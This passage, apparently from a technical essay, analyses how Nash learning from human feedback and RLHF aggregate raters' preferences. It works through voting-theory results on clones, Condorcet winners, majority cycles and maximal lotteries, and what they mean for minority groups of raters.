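| Red | 1 | 3/2 for each wording | 1/3 | 1/3 for both wordings together |
| Blue | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the Borda rule, adding a second wording of red turns a three-way tie into a win for green, because green usually beats both wordings and blue usually loses to both. At the equilibrium, red's total probability is still one third, split in any way between the two wordings, because an unbeaten policy has to balance the total probability of red against that of blue and green.

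Copies that everyone likes slightly less have an even stronger effect on the Borda rule. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that if A beats B by any margin, adding enough inferior clones of B makes B win, provided at least one voter prefers B to A. On the parent's prompt about a grandparent's death, one copy is enough. The secular response starts with a Borda score of 60% and the religious one with 40%. If we add a clumsier religious response that every rater ranks just below the original, the original wins 40% of comparisons with the secular response and all of those with its copy. Its average rises to 70%, above the secular response's 60%.

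Copies can also help a majority, as that one helped a minority. In the example with five raters, the Borda rule chose red, the favourite of the two outnumbered raters. Adding one inferior copy of blue, the majority's favourite, raises blue's score to 73% and lowers red's to 60%. Since models learn from text in which some views are far more common than others, the sample will probably contain more versions of the majority's answer.

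An equilibrium policy remains an equilibrium when an inferior copy of a response is added, because a rival policy that uses the copy does no better than one that uses the original. A group therefore gains nothing by flooding the set of responses with exact or inferior copies of its favourite. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a broader family of lotteries, which they use to compare language models rather than to train them.

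### Near-copies

Real paraphrases are rarely exact clones, because a few raters will always care about the wording. Take 101 raters, of whom 51 prefer the secular response and 50 the religious one. The equilibrium policy always gives the secular response. Then add a new wording of the religious response, with these rankings:

- 50 raters rank the new wording first, the old wording second and the secular response last.
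- 50 raters rank the secular response first, the old wording second and the new wording last.
- One rater ranks the new wording first, the secular response second and the old wording last.

All but one rater ranked the two wordings next to each other. But the new wording beats both the secular response and the old wording by 51 to 50, so it is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy switches to it completely.

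*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) uses this pattern of votes to prove that near-copies, however close, can change the outcome under any rule that chooses winners without a lottery and follows the majority when there are two options. Even with a million raters in each of the two large blocs, one rater could decide the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can also change a maximal lottery.

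The failure is less serious than it sounds, because a new wording can overturn a majority only by changing enough raters' choices to remove its lead. If 60% preferred the secular response, the new wording would have to win over at least 10% of all raters, and a wording that did so would deserve to be treated as a different answer. In Delemazure's data from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure skating, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result. Random dictatorship is even less sensitive to rewording. In the example with 101 raters, the chance of a secular response would fall only from 51/101 to 50/101.

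Standard reward learning is also sensitive to near-copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines an algorithm as robust if adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the rewards, and shows that standard reward learning fails this test. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so responses in crowded areas count for less. A developer can therefore fix much of this weakness without adopting NLHF, but has to decide how to measure the similarity of two responses.

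### The theorem that singles out maximal lotteries

Composition consistency is a stronger version of immunity to clones. It also determines how a rule should divide probability among the clones themselves. Let $p_b$ be the probability that a set of clones would receive if it were a single response $b$, and let $q_x$ be the probability of clone $x$ if the clones were the only responses. The axiom then requires

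$$\pi(x) = p_b\, q_x \quad\text{for every clone } x,$$

while responses outside the set keep the probabilities they had before. For example, if most raters prefer one wording of "red" in the colour cycle, that wording gets red's whole third.

Brandl and colleagues proved that a probabilistic voting rule satisfies population consistency and composition consistency if and only if it returns exactly the maximal lotteries. Their definition of a probabilistic voting rule includes further conditions. Voters have strict rankings, and the rule depends only on the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, so it is anonymous. The rule returns a convex set of lotteries that varies continuously with those fractions and almost always contains only one lottery. When there are two options and all voters prefer the same one, the rule chooses it with certainty. The rule must also be defined for every finite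 menu drawn from an infinite set of options.

The result depends on these conditions. If the rule did not have to respect a unanimous choice between two options, a rule that reverses every voter's ranking and then computes the maximal lottery would also satisfy both consistency axioms. If there were never more than three options, a variant of maximal lotteries that cubes each majority margin would satisfy the axioms too.

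The axioms separate the main alternatives as follows.

| Axiom | Borda rule | Random dictatorship | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity to exact clones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Composition consistency | No | No | Yes |
| Always chooses a Condorcet winner | No | No | Yes |

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine voting rules as ways of ranking AI systems. Only maximal lotteries combine population consistency, immunity to clones and the choice of a Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise a later theorem by Brandl and Brandt that derives maximal lotteries from different axioms: anonymity, Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. These resemble the conditions that Kenneth Arrow proved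 incompatible for rules without lotteries. The newer theorem needs extra assumptions about how people compare lotteries.

### Majority rule inside the axioms

Composition consistency concerns duplicates, but it also rules out a proportional share. For the parent's prompt, with the compromise response included, the 60 secular raters rank the responses in the order secular, compromise, religious, and the 40 religious raters rank them in the opposite order. Every rater puts the compromise next to both the religious response and the secular response, so it is a clone of each.

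Consider a rule that treats all responses alike, and let $f(x)$ be the probability it gives to one of two responses when a share $x$ of raters prefers it. If the compromise and the religious response form one set, the secular response faces that set with 60% support and gets probability $f(0.6)$. If instead the secular response and the compromise form one set, that set gets $f(0.6)$ against the religious response. Within the set, 60% of raters prefer the secular response, so it gets $f(0.6)$ of the set's probability. The two calculations have to agree:

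$$f(0.6) = f(0.6)^2.$$

The only solutions are 0 and 1. The same argument works for any other share at which the rule returns a single lottery, and it excludes the 60/40 policy and every intermediate rule in Saunders's family. Population consistency and unanimity then ensure that the larger side gets the 1.

Someone who favours proportional shares can therefore accept everything in the table except its last two rows, and has a principled reason to reject composition consistency. Suppose there are two religious responses, and all the religious raters prefer the traditional one while all the secular raters prefer the vaguer one. Random dictatorship gives 40% of the output to the traditional response, because only raters whose favourite is religious affect which religious response appears. Composition consistency gives everyone a say in that choice, so the secular majority would decide which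 response represents the religious minority.

Brandl and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that replaces composition consistency with ordinary immunity to clones. There they must also require that a Condorcet winner always wins, because random dictatorship satisfies all the other axioms. The theorem is thus a strong argument for anyone who already believes that the majority should decide between two responses, since it shows how to extend that principle to many responses, but it gives the 40 religious raters no independent reason to accept the principle.

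### The guarantee, group by group

The promise that $P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12$ concerns a rater drawn at random from the whole population. Let $P_g(\pi^* \succ \pi')$ be the same probability when the rater comes from group $g$. The promise is then a weighted average over the groups:

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') = \sum_g w_g\, P_g(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12.$$

On the parent's prompt, secular raters always prefer the equilibrium policy to a rival that always gives the religious response, and religious raters never do. The average preference for the equilibrium policy is therefore $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$. This is above the guaranteed minimum of 0.5, even though 40% of raters prefer the rival every time.

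A group's size determines what the promise is worth to it. All the other groups together can contribute at most $1 - w_g$ to the average, so group $g$ has to supply the rest:

$$P_g(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2w_g}.$$

A group with 90% of the raters will prefer the equilibrium policy to any rival in at least 44% of comparisons, and a group with 60% will prefer it in at least 17%. For a group with half the raters or fewer, the bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing.

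Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to each of the others by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, in which 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 2 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 3 to model 1. If English speakers make up 51% of users, model 1 beats model 3 overall by 50.6% to 49.4%. The maximal lottery then always chooses model 1, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. If the English share falls to 49%, the lottery chooses model 3 almost half the time.

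They found a similar problem in votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The maximal lottery for all the votes selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with users in some languages. For the five pairs of models that divided users most, two randomly drawn language groups disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time. Speakers of other languages often preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. These votes compare whole models on many different prompts, so some of the disagreement may reflect how well a model writes Polish or Chinese rather than a conflict of values. The dataset's only information about users was their language, so it can't be used to identify minorities within a language group.

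## When one response beats all others

The maximal lottery that Khalaf and colleagues computed from all the LMArena votes contained only one model, because no other model could beat it. Likewise, when one response to a prompt is a Condorcet winner, it excludes every other response. How NLHF treats minorities therefore depends on how often prompts have a Condorcet winner and whether the same people keep being outvoted.

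### Why the winner takes everything

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no two responses tie, an equilibrium policy always gives the same response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. They also show that the equilibrium is then unique.

Suppose an equilibrium policy always gives response $y^*$. No policy can beat it, including one that always gives some other response $y$, so $P(y^* \succ y) \ge \tfrac12$. Since there are no ties, the inequality is strict. This holds for every other response $y$, so $y^*$ is a Condorcet winner.

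Now suppose $y^*$ is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives it wins at least half the time against any rival, so it is an equilibrium. Any other policy $\pi$ sometimes gives a different response, and then it loses to a rival that always gives $y^*$:

$$P(y^* \succ \pi) = \tfrac12\,\pi(y^*) + \sum_{y \ne y^*} \pi(y)\,P(y^* \succ y) > \tfrac12.$$

The theorem excludes ties because if raters split 50/50 between two responses, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Duersch and colleagues had already shown in 2012 that a symmetric game of this kind has a single-response equilibrium unless it is a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues added the proof that this equilibrium is unique.

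If 51% of raters share a favourite response, the policy therefore gives that response all the probability. The favourite beats every other response by at least 51 to 49, however those raters rank the rest and whatever the other raters prefer. The policy is the same whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. With 100 raters and two responses, if two people change sides, the policy can switch from always giving one response to always giving the other.

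### Red or blue

A Condorcet winner can be the response that a large minority likes least. In the earlier example with five raters, three rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue, so blue is the Condorcet winner although two raters put it last. Maura-Rivero et al. and Liu et al. both use this profile to compare the two training methods. Across the raters' pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF leads to red, whereas the equilibrium policy answers blue.

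Suppose each rater values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.5 and her last at 0.

| Output | Each of the two red-first raters | Each of the three blue-first raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (RLHF) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Blue (equilibrium) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Moving from red to blue takes the minority from the best possible result to the worst, and the majority from a middling result to the best.

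Maura-Rivero and colleagues think blue is clearly the right answer because more than half the raters like it best. In their view, a Condorcet winner also represents the whole group, and they cite Condorcet, who saw it as a consensus choice. They also think adding green should not have changed the answer. When they trained models on comparisons between red and blue alone, both methods produced a model that answered blue, and adding green changed only the RLHF model's answer.

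One reply is that red is closer to a consensus because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group of raters strongly objects. On this view green is relevant because its place in the rankings gives some indication of how much raters mind losing their first choice. The blue-first raters still prefer red to green, whereas the red-first raters rank blue last.

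The averages in the table favor red partly because each rater's values are evenly spaced. The Borda rule implicitly uses the same spacing, which is why the averages match the Borda win rates of 70% and 60%. Suppose instead that the blue-first raters value red at $v$. The average value of red is then $0.4 + 0.6v$, against 0.6 for blue, so red is better on average only if $v$ is above one third. If these raters find red almost as bad as green, blue has the higher average, even though the comparisons are the same.

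Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism that the Borda rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That criticism has less force here, since red is somebody's favourite. The Borda rule helps this minority by luck, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to protect minorities. As the previous section showed, adding one inferior copy of blue to the pool puts blue on top.

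The example is therefore a failure of RLHF only if the majority is entitled to its favourite response. The equilibrium policy leaves two people in five with their last choice, so it fails if the aim is to avoid that.

### The same losers on every prompt

A group of raters has much less to complain about if it loses on one prompt than if it loses on every prompt. The NLHF objective is an average over all prompts, but each prompt is a separate contest, so the objective doesn't make up for a group's losses on some prompts with wins on others.

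To see why, let $\rho(x_0)$ be the share of prompts that are $x_0$, and suppose that on this prompt some distribution of responses $\mu$ beats the policy $\pi^*$. A rival can copy $\pi^*$ on every other prompt and use $\mu$ on this one. Its overall win rate is

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi^*) = \tfrac12\big(1-\rho(x_0)\big) + \rho(x_0)\,P_{x_0}(\mu \succ \pi^*) > \tfrac12,$$

so $\pi^*$ was not an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy must therefore be unbeatable on every prompt that ever comes up, including the rare ones. If it gave a minority its preferred response on one prompt to compensate for losses elsewhere, a rival could beat it by siding with the majority there too.

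The argument assumes that the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network can't quite do this, because training on one prompt also changes its responses to others. But nothing in the objective makes those changes favor people who have been losing. RLHF has the same limitation, since its objective also averages over prompts.

Suppose 100 contested prompts each have two responses, and raters split 60 to 40 on every one. If the same 40% are always in the minority, they never get the response they prefer, while everyone else gets it all 100 times. Now suppose instead that each rater has an independent 60% chance of being in the majority on each prompt. She gets her preferred response about 60 times, and almost everybody gets it between 45 and 75 times. The average rater does equally well in both cases. The preference model also learns from the same 60/40 splits,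 so NLHF trains the same policy.

Political theorists have long worried about groups in the first position. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the legal scholar Lani Guinier argued that majority rule is fair when majorities shift, because today's losers may win tomorrow, which gives today's winners a reason to be considerate. A fixed majority has no such reason. One of her examples is a Chicago high school where students voted on the music for the prom. Each song won a fair vote, but because the white majority's favourites kept winning, the programme as a whole included little that Black students wanted. They organised their own prom.

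The philosopher Thomas Christiano makes a related argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He separates the problem of persistent minorities from that of tyranny, because a majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well but rely on its own idea of good treatment. He argues that people have an interest in living in a world that makes sense to them and in correcting the biases of others, and that a group that always loses can do neither. Christiano treats this as a limit on the authority of democratic decisions, even when everyone has an equal vote.

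Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can ignore them or use another chatbot, which is harder to do with a government. That weakens the argument, but less so if the leading models all learn from similar pools of raters, because the same people then lose with each of them. In one respect the minority is worse off than in politics. A party in a legislature can support one bill in return for help on another, and a majority that cares little about an issue can give way on it. Raters never meet to make such deals, and the objective does not allow trades between prompts.

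The minority's losses may also be hard to notice. If the groups disagree on only 5% of prompts and are happy with the policy on the rest, the minority gets what it wants 95% of the time. Its satisfaction would look excellent in a survey, even if the other 5% included every question about religion or family life on which it differs from the majority. Rules that spread wins across many decisions would have to track these losses, and NLHF doesn't track them.

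### How often should we expect a winner?

Most of these worries would fade if prompts rarely had a Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues argue that they rarely do. Their argument uses the Luce model, which gives each response $y_i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A rater picks her first choice at random with probability proportional to weight, then keeps picking from the remaining responses in the same way until she has ranked them all. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption voting theorists call impartial culture.

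For a fixed number $m \ge 3$ of raters and a growing number $n$ of responses, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks at the rate

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of raters, rounded up. The exponent is $-\tfrac12$ for three raters, $-\tfrac23$ for five, and $-1$ for any even number. For larger odd panels it approaches $-1$.

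A rough calculation for three raters, 10,000 responses and equal weights shows where the rate comes from. A response is a Condorcet winner if no two of the three raters rank the same rival above it. Suppose a response is at the edge of the top 1% for all three. The probability that two particular raters both rank a given rival above it is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in 10,000. Among 10,000 rivals we would expect about one such rival for each pair of raters, so the response has some chance of avoiding them all. A response much further down the rankings would almost certainly lose to some rival. The probability that a given response is in the top 1% for all three raters is one in a million. With 10,000 responses, the chance that at least one of them is in the top 1% for all three is about 1%, which is $n^{-1/2}$.

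Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that, under impartial culture, the probability that one candidate beats all others falls to zero as the number of candidates grows. Robert May (not the Kenneth May of the majority rule theorem) proved it in 1971, and Sauermann found the exact rate for odd panels in 2022. Liu and colleagues extended the result to unequal weights, as long as the weights stay between fixed bounds. They also simulated three to six raters and 100 to 400 responses, giving one response up to about 1.65 times the weight of the others, and the probabilities followed the predicted rate.

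They conclude that NLHF will usually end in a mixture of responses, and so can preserve minority preferences even without a pull towards the reference model. Under the model's assumptions, the mathematics supports the claim that NLHF will usually end in a mixture. But a mixture isn't enough to preserve minority preferences, because it can consist entirely of different wordings of the majority's answer.

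The Luce model also has no minority groups with shared preferences, because all raters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. A rater who dislikes the most popular response does so by chance, and she has no like-minded group that would lose with her on the next prompt. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption. In a panel of 101 raters, up to 49 can have any rankings, even identical ones, and the probability of a winner still falls to zero. But the other 52 must still draw independently from the Luce model. The result therefore doesn't cover the case that most threatens a minority, a bloc of 51 raters with a shared favourite, which always produces a winner.

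### Many responses or many raters

The order in which the numbers grow matters as much as the model. Liu and colleagues hold the number of raters fixed and let the number of responses increase without limit. Hold the responses fixed instead, and add raters. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ is

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards $r(y_i) = \log \lambda_i$. If one response has a larger weight than all the others, more than half of the rater population prefers it to each of them. As the panel grows, its vote shares approach those of the population, and the probability that it has a Condorcet winner approaches 1. Another theorem in the same paper shows that when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model without ties, RLHF and NLHF both produce policies that always output the Condorcet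 winner.

The panel doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose one response has 1.5 times the weight of every other, so that each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it to any given alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, the probability that it fails to win a majority against one alternative is at most $e^{-0.02m}$. Adding this up over all the alternatives gives

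$$\Pr(\text{no Condorcet winner}) \le (n-1)\,e^{-0.02m}.$$

| Number of responses | Raters that ensure at least a 99% chance of a winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 340 |
| 1,000 | about 580 |
| 1,000,000 | about 920 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of responses requires only about 115 more raters. When there is a clear favourite, a moderately large panel is therefore enough even for a vast number of responses. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens in general when the numbers of raters and responses grow together.

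If NLHF's preference model is accurate, the limit with many raters is more realistic than the limit with many responses. The model's estimated shares then describe a large population, not just the few people who happened to see a prompt. This holds even though any project has a finite number of raters, while a language model can write an almost unlimited number of responses.

The Luce model also treats long lists of responses unrealistically. Suppose one excellent answer has a weight of 1,000, and a million poor ones have a weight of 1 each. A rater prefers the excellent answer to any given poor one 99.9% of the time. Yet she ranks it first with probability $1{,}000/1{,}001{,}000$, or about one in a thousand, because each poor answer has an independent chance to beat it. A real rater who prefers a correct answer to one piece of nonsense will prefer it to a million others, and one who dislikes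 a religious answer will probably dislike its paraphrases too. When preferences over similar responses are correlated in this way, adding more of them gives a strong answer far fewer additional chances to lose.

There may also be no response that beats all others if the best answer has a hundred wordings of nearly equal quality, because small differences in taste could produce a cycle among them. The equilibrium would then be a mixture of those wordings, but a group that wanted a different answer would gain nothing from it.

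The theorems describe the policy that training aims for. Liu and colleagues also caution that a trained model may collapse only partly, because raters usually compare only a few responses and developers stop training before the policy reaches its optimum.

### Few responses, and responses along a line

When there are only a few substantively different answers, it is common for one to beat all the others. Liu and colleagues simulated three responses, choosing the shares of raters who hold each of the six possible rankings at random, with every combination of shares equally likely. About 6% of the combinations produced a majority cycle. With three responses and no ties, there is a Condorcet winner whenever there is no cycle, so the other 94% or so had one. If three raters each pick a ranking of three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is one in eighteen.

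With four or more responses, one can beat all the others even when some of the others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat one another in a circle by narrow margins, while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives the fourth. They also prove that a cycle is almost certain to exist when there are many responses. No single reward scale can match every majority preference when there is a cycle, but the equilibrium may still be a single response.

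Preferences often have a structure that prevents cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a Condorcet winner exists if the options can be placed along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Responses might lie on a line from cautious to blunt, or from politically left-wing to right-wing.

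With an odd number of raters, the winner is the median rater's favourite. The median rater and everyone whose favourite is at the same point or further left prefer it to any response on its right, and together they are more than half of the raters. The same argument applies to any response on its left.

A response that beats all others can benefit minorities. On the parent's prompt about a grandparent's death, suppose 45% of raters like the secular response best, 45% the religious one, and 10% the one with both explanations. Both larger groups rank the combined response second, so it beats each of the others by 55 to 45. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives it, and both larger groups avoid their last choice. Random dictatorship would give it only 10% of the time.

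But with the original 60 to 40 split, the median rater is secular, so the compromise loses. Single-peaked preferences help a minority when no bloc has a majority and a compromise lies between the groups.

Black's guarantee also fails when responses differ in more than one way that matters. An answer about capital punishment can be for or against it, long or short, and more or less certain. Raters who weigh these features differently can produce a cycle even if each rater's ranking is sensible.

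There is little direct evidence on how often raters' preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a cycle in the preferences of a large electorate, which shows that cycles occur in practice but not how often. The LMArena result suggests that cycles are uncommon, but it concerns whole models, and preferences on individual prompts could be very different.

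A developer with a preference model could measure how often one answer beats all the others by sampling several distinct answers to each contested prompt, estimating the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other in every pair, and counting the prompts that have such a winner. Pairs with shares close to 50% would be difficult. If the true share is 52% and the model estimates 49%, it reverses the majority, which could create a cycle that doesn't exist among the raters or hide one that does.

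## When majorities run in a cycle

When no response to a prompt beats all the others, the equilibrium policy has to mix several responses. Liu and colleagues think NLHF can preserve minority preferences because it mixes responses in this way. Whether it does depends on which responses the mixture contains and how often each appears.

These cases are unusual in elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review by Gehrlein and Lepelley of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that majority cycles occur but are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations of 15 voters with the kind of preferences political scientists often assume. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of the simulations with three alternatives, but in only 59% of those with 50.

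### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a better-paid job in another city. Response A advises her to take it, response B to ask whether she can do the job remotely, and response C to turn it down. Suppose also that majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by positive margins $m_{AB}$, $m_{BC}$, and $m_{CA}$.

An equilibrium policy with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ must not lose to a rival that always gives A, always gives B or always gives C. In that order, the conditions are

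$$p_C\,m_{CA} \ge p_B\,m_{AB}, \qquad p_A\,m_{AB} \ge p_C\,m_{BC}, \qquad p_B\,m_{BC} \ge p_A\,m_{CA}.$$

If any of the probabilities were zero, these conditions would force the other two to be zero as well, so all three are positive. The product of the three left sides equals the product of the three right sides, which is possible only if each condition holds with equality. Therefore

$$p_A : p_B : p_C \;=\; m_{BC} : m_{CA} : m_{AB}.$$

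The probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. The policy includes A because A beats B. If B's lead over C grows, a rival that always gives B does better against the mixture, so the policy has to give A more often to stop that rival from winning.

With more responses there is no formula this simple, but linear programming can find the equilibrium. The equilibrium is nearly always unique. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) cites a proof that there is exactly one maximal lottery whenever the number of voters is odd and none of them is indifferent between two options. Without ties, a mixture contains at least three responses. If it contained only two, a rival could beat it by always giving whichever of the two beats the other.

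### Groups of 40%, 35% and 25%

Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the other 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the equilibrium policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. C, the favourite of the 25% group, appears more often than B, the favourite of the 35% group.

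Random dictatorship would instead give the three responses 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The max-min rule would give each a third of the time if benefits are evenly spaced.

The same calculation works for any three groups with these rankings. Let their sizes be $a$, $b$ and $c$, each below one half. The margin of B over C is $a + b - c$, which equals $1 - 2c$, and the other margins follow the same pattern. They always add up to 1, so

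$$p_A = 1 - 2c, \qquad p_B = 1 - 2a, \qquad p_C = 1 - 2b.$$

The more raters rank a response second, the less often it appears. The number who rank it first is not part of its formula. The responses' shares match the group sizes only when all three groups are equally large.

This can have perverse results. Suppose 5% of raters switch from the ranking C, A, B to the ranking B, C, A, which moves A from second place to last, and no one else changes their ranking. The groups are now 40%, 40% and 20%, and A's probability rises from 50% to 60%. The switch increased B's lead over C, so A must appear more often to keep B from beating the policy. B, which these raters now like best, still appears 20% of the time.

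To compare the effect on each group with that of RLHF, suppose raters value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. B wins 55% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. B therefore has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a pull towards the reference model always gives B.

| Group | Ranking | Favourite appears at the equilibrium | Benefit at the equilibrium | Benefit under RLHF |
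|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 35% | B, C, A | 20% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 25% | C, A, B | 30% | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Average rater | | 34.5% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The equilibrium is much better than RLHF for the smallest group, and its worst-served group gets a benefit of 0.35 instead of 0. But the worst-served group is now the one with 35% of raters, and it would be for any value of the middle choice between 0 and 1. The average benefit is 0.50, no higher than if the model picked one of the three responses at random, which would give every group 0.50. The two averages match in every three-response cycle with evenly spaced benefits, because the equilibrium policy ties with each response and so wins half its comparisons on average, and with this spacing the average win rate equals the average benefit.

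A group's share also depends on which other responses are available. If the model could give only A or B, it would always give A, which 65% of raters prefer. Adding C, which beats A but loses to B, raises B's probability from zero to 20%. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses a similar example with three voters to prove that maximal lotteries are not regular, meaning that a new option can increase the probability of an old one. In that example, an outvoted option's probability rises from zero to one third. A minority that never saw its favourite response can therefore start to see it often, even if it gains no supporters.

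### The example behind the diversity claim

Munos and colleagues supported their claim about diversity with an example with three types of rater and three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. Each type has a firm preference on one pair and is evenly split on the other two. Type 1 makes up $\tfrac13 - \varepsilon$ of the raters, and types 2 and 3 make up $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ each, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, RLHF always gives $y_1$. The equilibrium policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ each, and $y_3$ with probability $\tfrac13 - \varepsilon$.

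Munos and colleagues consider this closer to the diversity of the raters, because each type prefers a different response and all three responses appear about equally often. When $\varepsilon = 0$ the match is perfect. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is not:

| Type | Share of raters | Firm preference | How often the preferred response appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | $y_2$ over $y_1$ | 38% |
| 2 | 38% | $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 38% |
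| 3 | 38% | $y_3$ over $y_2$ | 23% |

The three probabilities equal the three group sizes, but each response's probability is the size of a group other than the one that prefers it. Only type 1 has a firm view on $y_1$ against $y_2$, so the margin between those two responses equals the size of type 1. By the three-response rule, that margin is the probability of $y_3$, the response type 3 prefers. Type 3's response therefore appears less often if type 1 shrinks.

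One might object that these types are unrealistic. A rater who is indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_3$, and between $y_2$ and $y_3$, ought to be indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_2$ as well. However, the same numbers can come from raters with ordinary rankings. If half of type 1 rank the responses $y_2, y_1, y_3$ and the other half rank them $y_3, y_2, y_1$, they all prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and split evenly on the other pairs. Dividing the other types in the same way leaves only three rankings in the whole population:

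- 38% of raters rank the responses $y_1, y_3, y_2$.
- 31% rank them $y_2, y_1, y_3$.
- 31% rank them $y_3, y_2, y_1$.

The same number of raters now like $y_2$ best as like $y_3$ best, yet $y_2$ appears 38% of the time and $y_3$ only 23%.

### Gradual and sudden changes

The example does show another advantage of the equilibrium, which is its stability. If $\varepsilon$ moves from just above zero to just below it, RLHF switches from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$, while the equilibrium probabilities hardly change. Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as changing smoothly with the make-up of the population. This helps a developer with a limited panel of raters, since a few people joining or leaving would not overturn the model's behaviour. It also protects groups from losing everything because of a tiny change in the panel.

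The protection lasts only while the majorities form a cycle. Suppose the three groups in the job example have sizes 49%, 26% and 25%. The equilibrium policy gives A 50% of the time, B 2% and C 48%. If the sizes change to 51%, 25% and 24%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and the policy always gives A. C's share of the output falls from 48% to zero, although the group that likes C best shrinks by only one percentage point.

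In the earlier example of English and Spanish speakers from Khalaf and colleagues, the policy jumps in the same way when a narrow majority reverses. Khalaf and colleagues add that small shifts can move a maximal lottery even when no majority reverses. This happens most easily when all the contests are close. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 51% to 49%, so each response appears a third of the time. If another 2% of raters come to prefer A to B, that contest becomes 53% to 47% and its margin triples. The policy then gives C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, although nobody has changed their mind about C. In the example by Munos and colleagues, the three margins always add up to 1, which rules out swings of this size.

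### Responses that never appear

When there are many responses, an equilibrium policy may never give most of them. Voting theorists define the Smith set as the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the job example, it contains all three. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, an equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set.

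To see why, suppose a policy $\pi$ gives responses from the Smith set with probability $s$, where $0 < s < 1$. A rival can use only those responses, in the same proportions as $\pi$ does. It ties with $\pi$ when $\pi$ also gives a response from the set, and wins a majority when $\pi$ gives any other:

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi) = \tfrac12\,s + q\,(1-s) > \tfrac12, \qquad q > \tfrac12.$$

So $\pi$ was not an equilibrium. If $s$ is zero, a rival that always gives one response from the Smith set wins.

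The equilibrium policy can exclude the response that more raters rank first than any other. On the parent's prompt about a grandparent's death, suppose three responses are secular and one is religious. Secular raters, who make up 60%, all rank the religious response last and divide equally among three rankings that put the secular responses in a cycle. The other 40% are religious. They rank the religious response first and divide equally among the same three rankings of the secular ones. Each secular response is the favourite of only 20% of raters, but each beats the religious one by 60% to 40%. The equilibrium policy gives each secular response a third of the time and never gives the religious one. Its output varies, but religious raters care far less about which secular response they get than about whether the response is religious.

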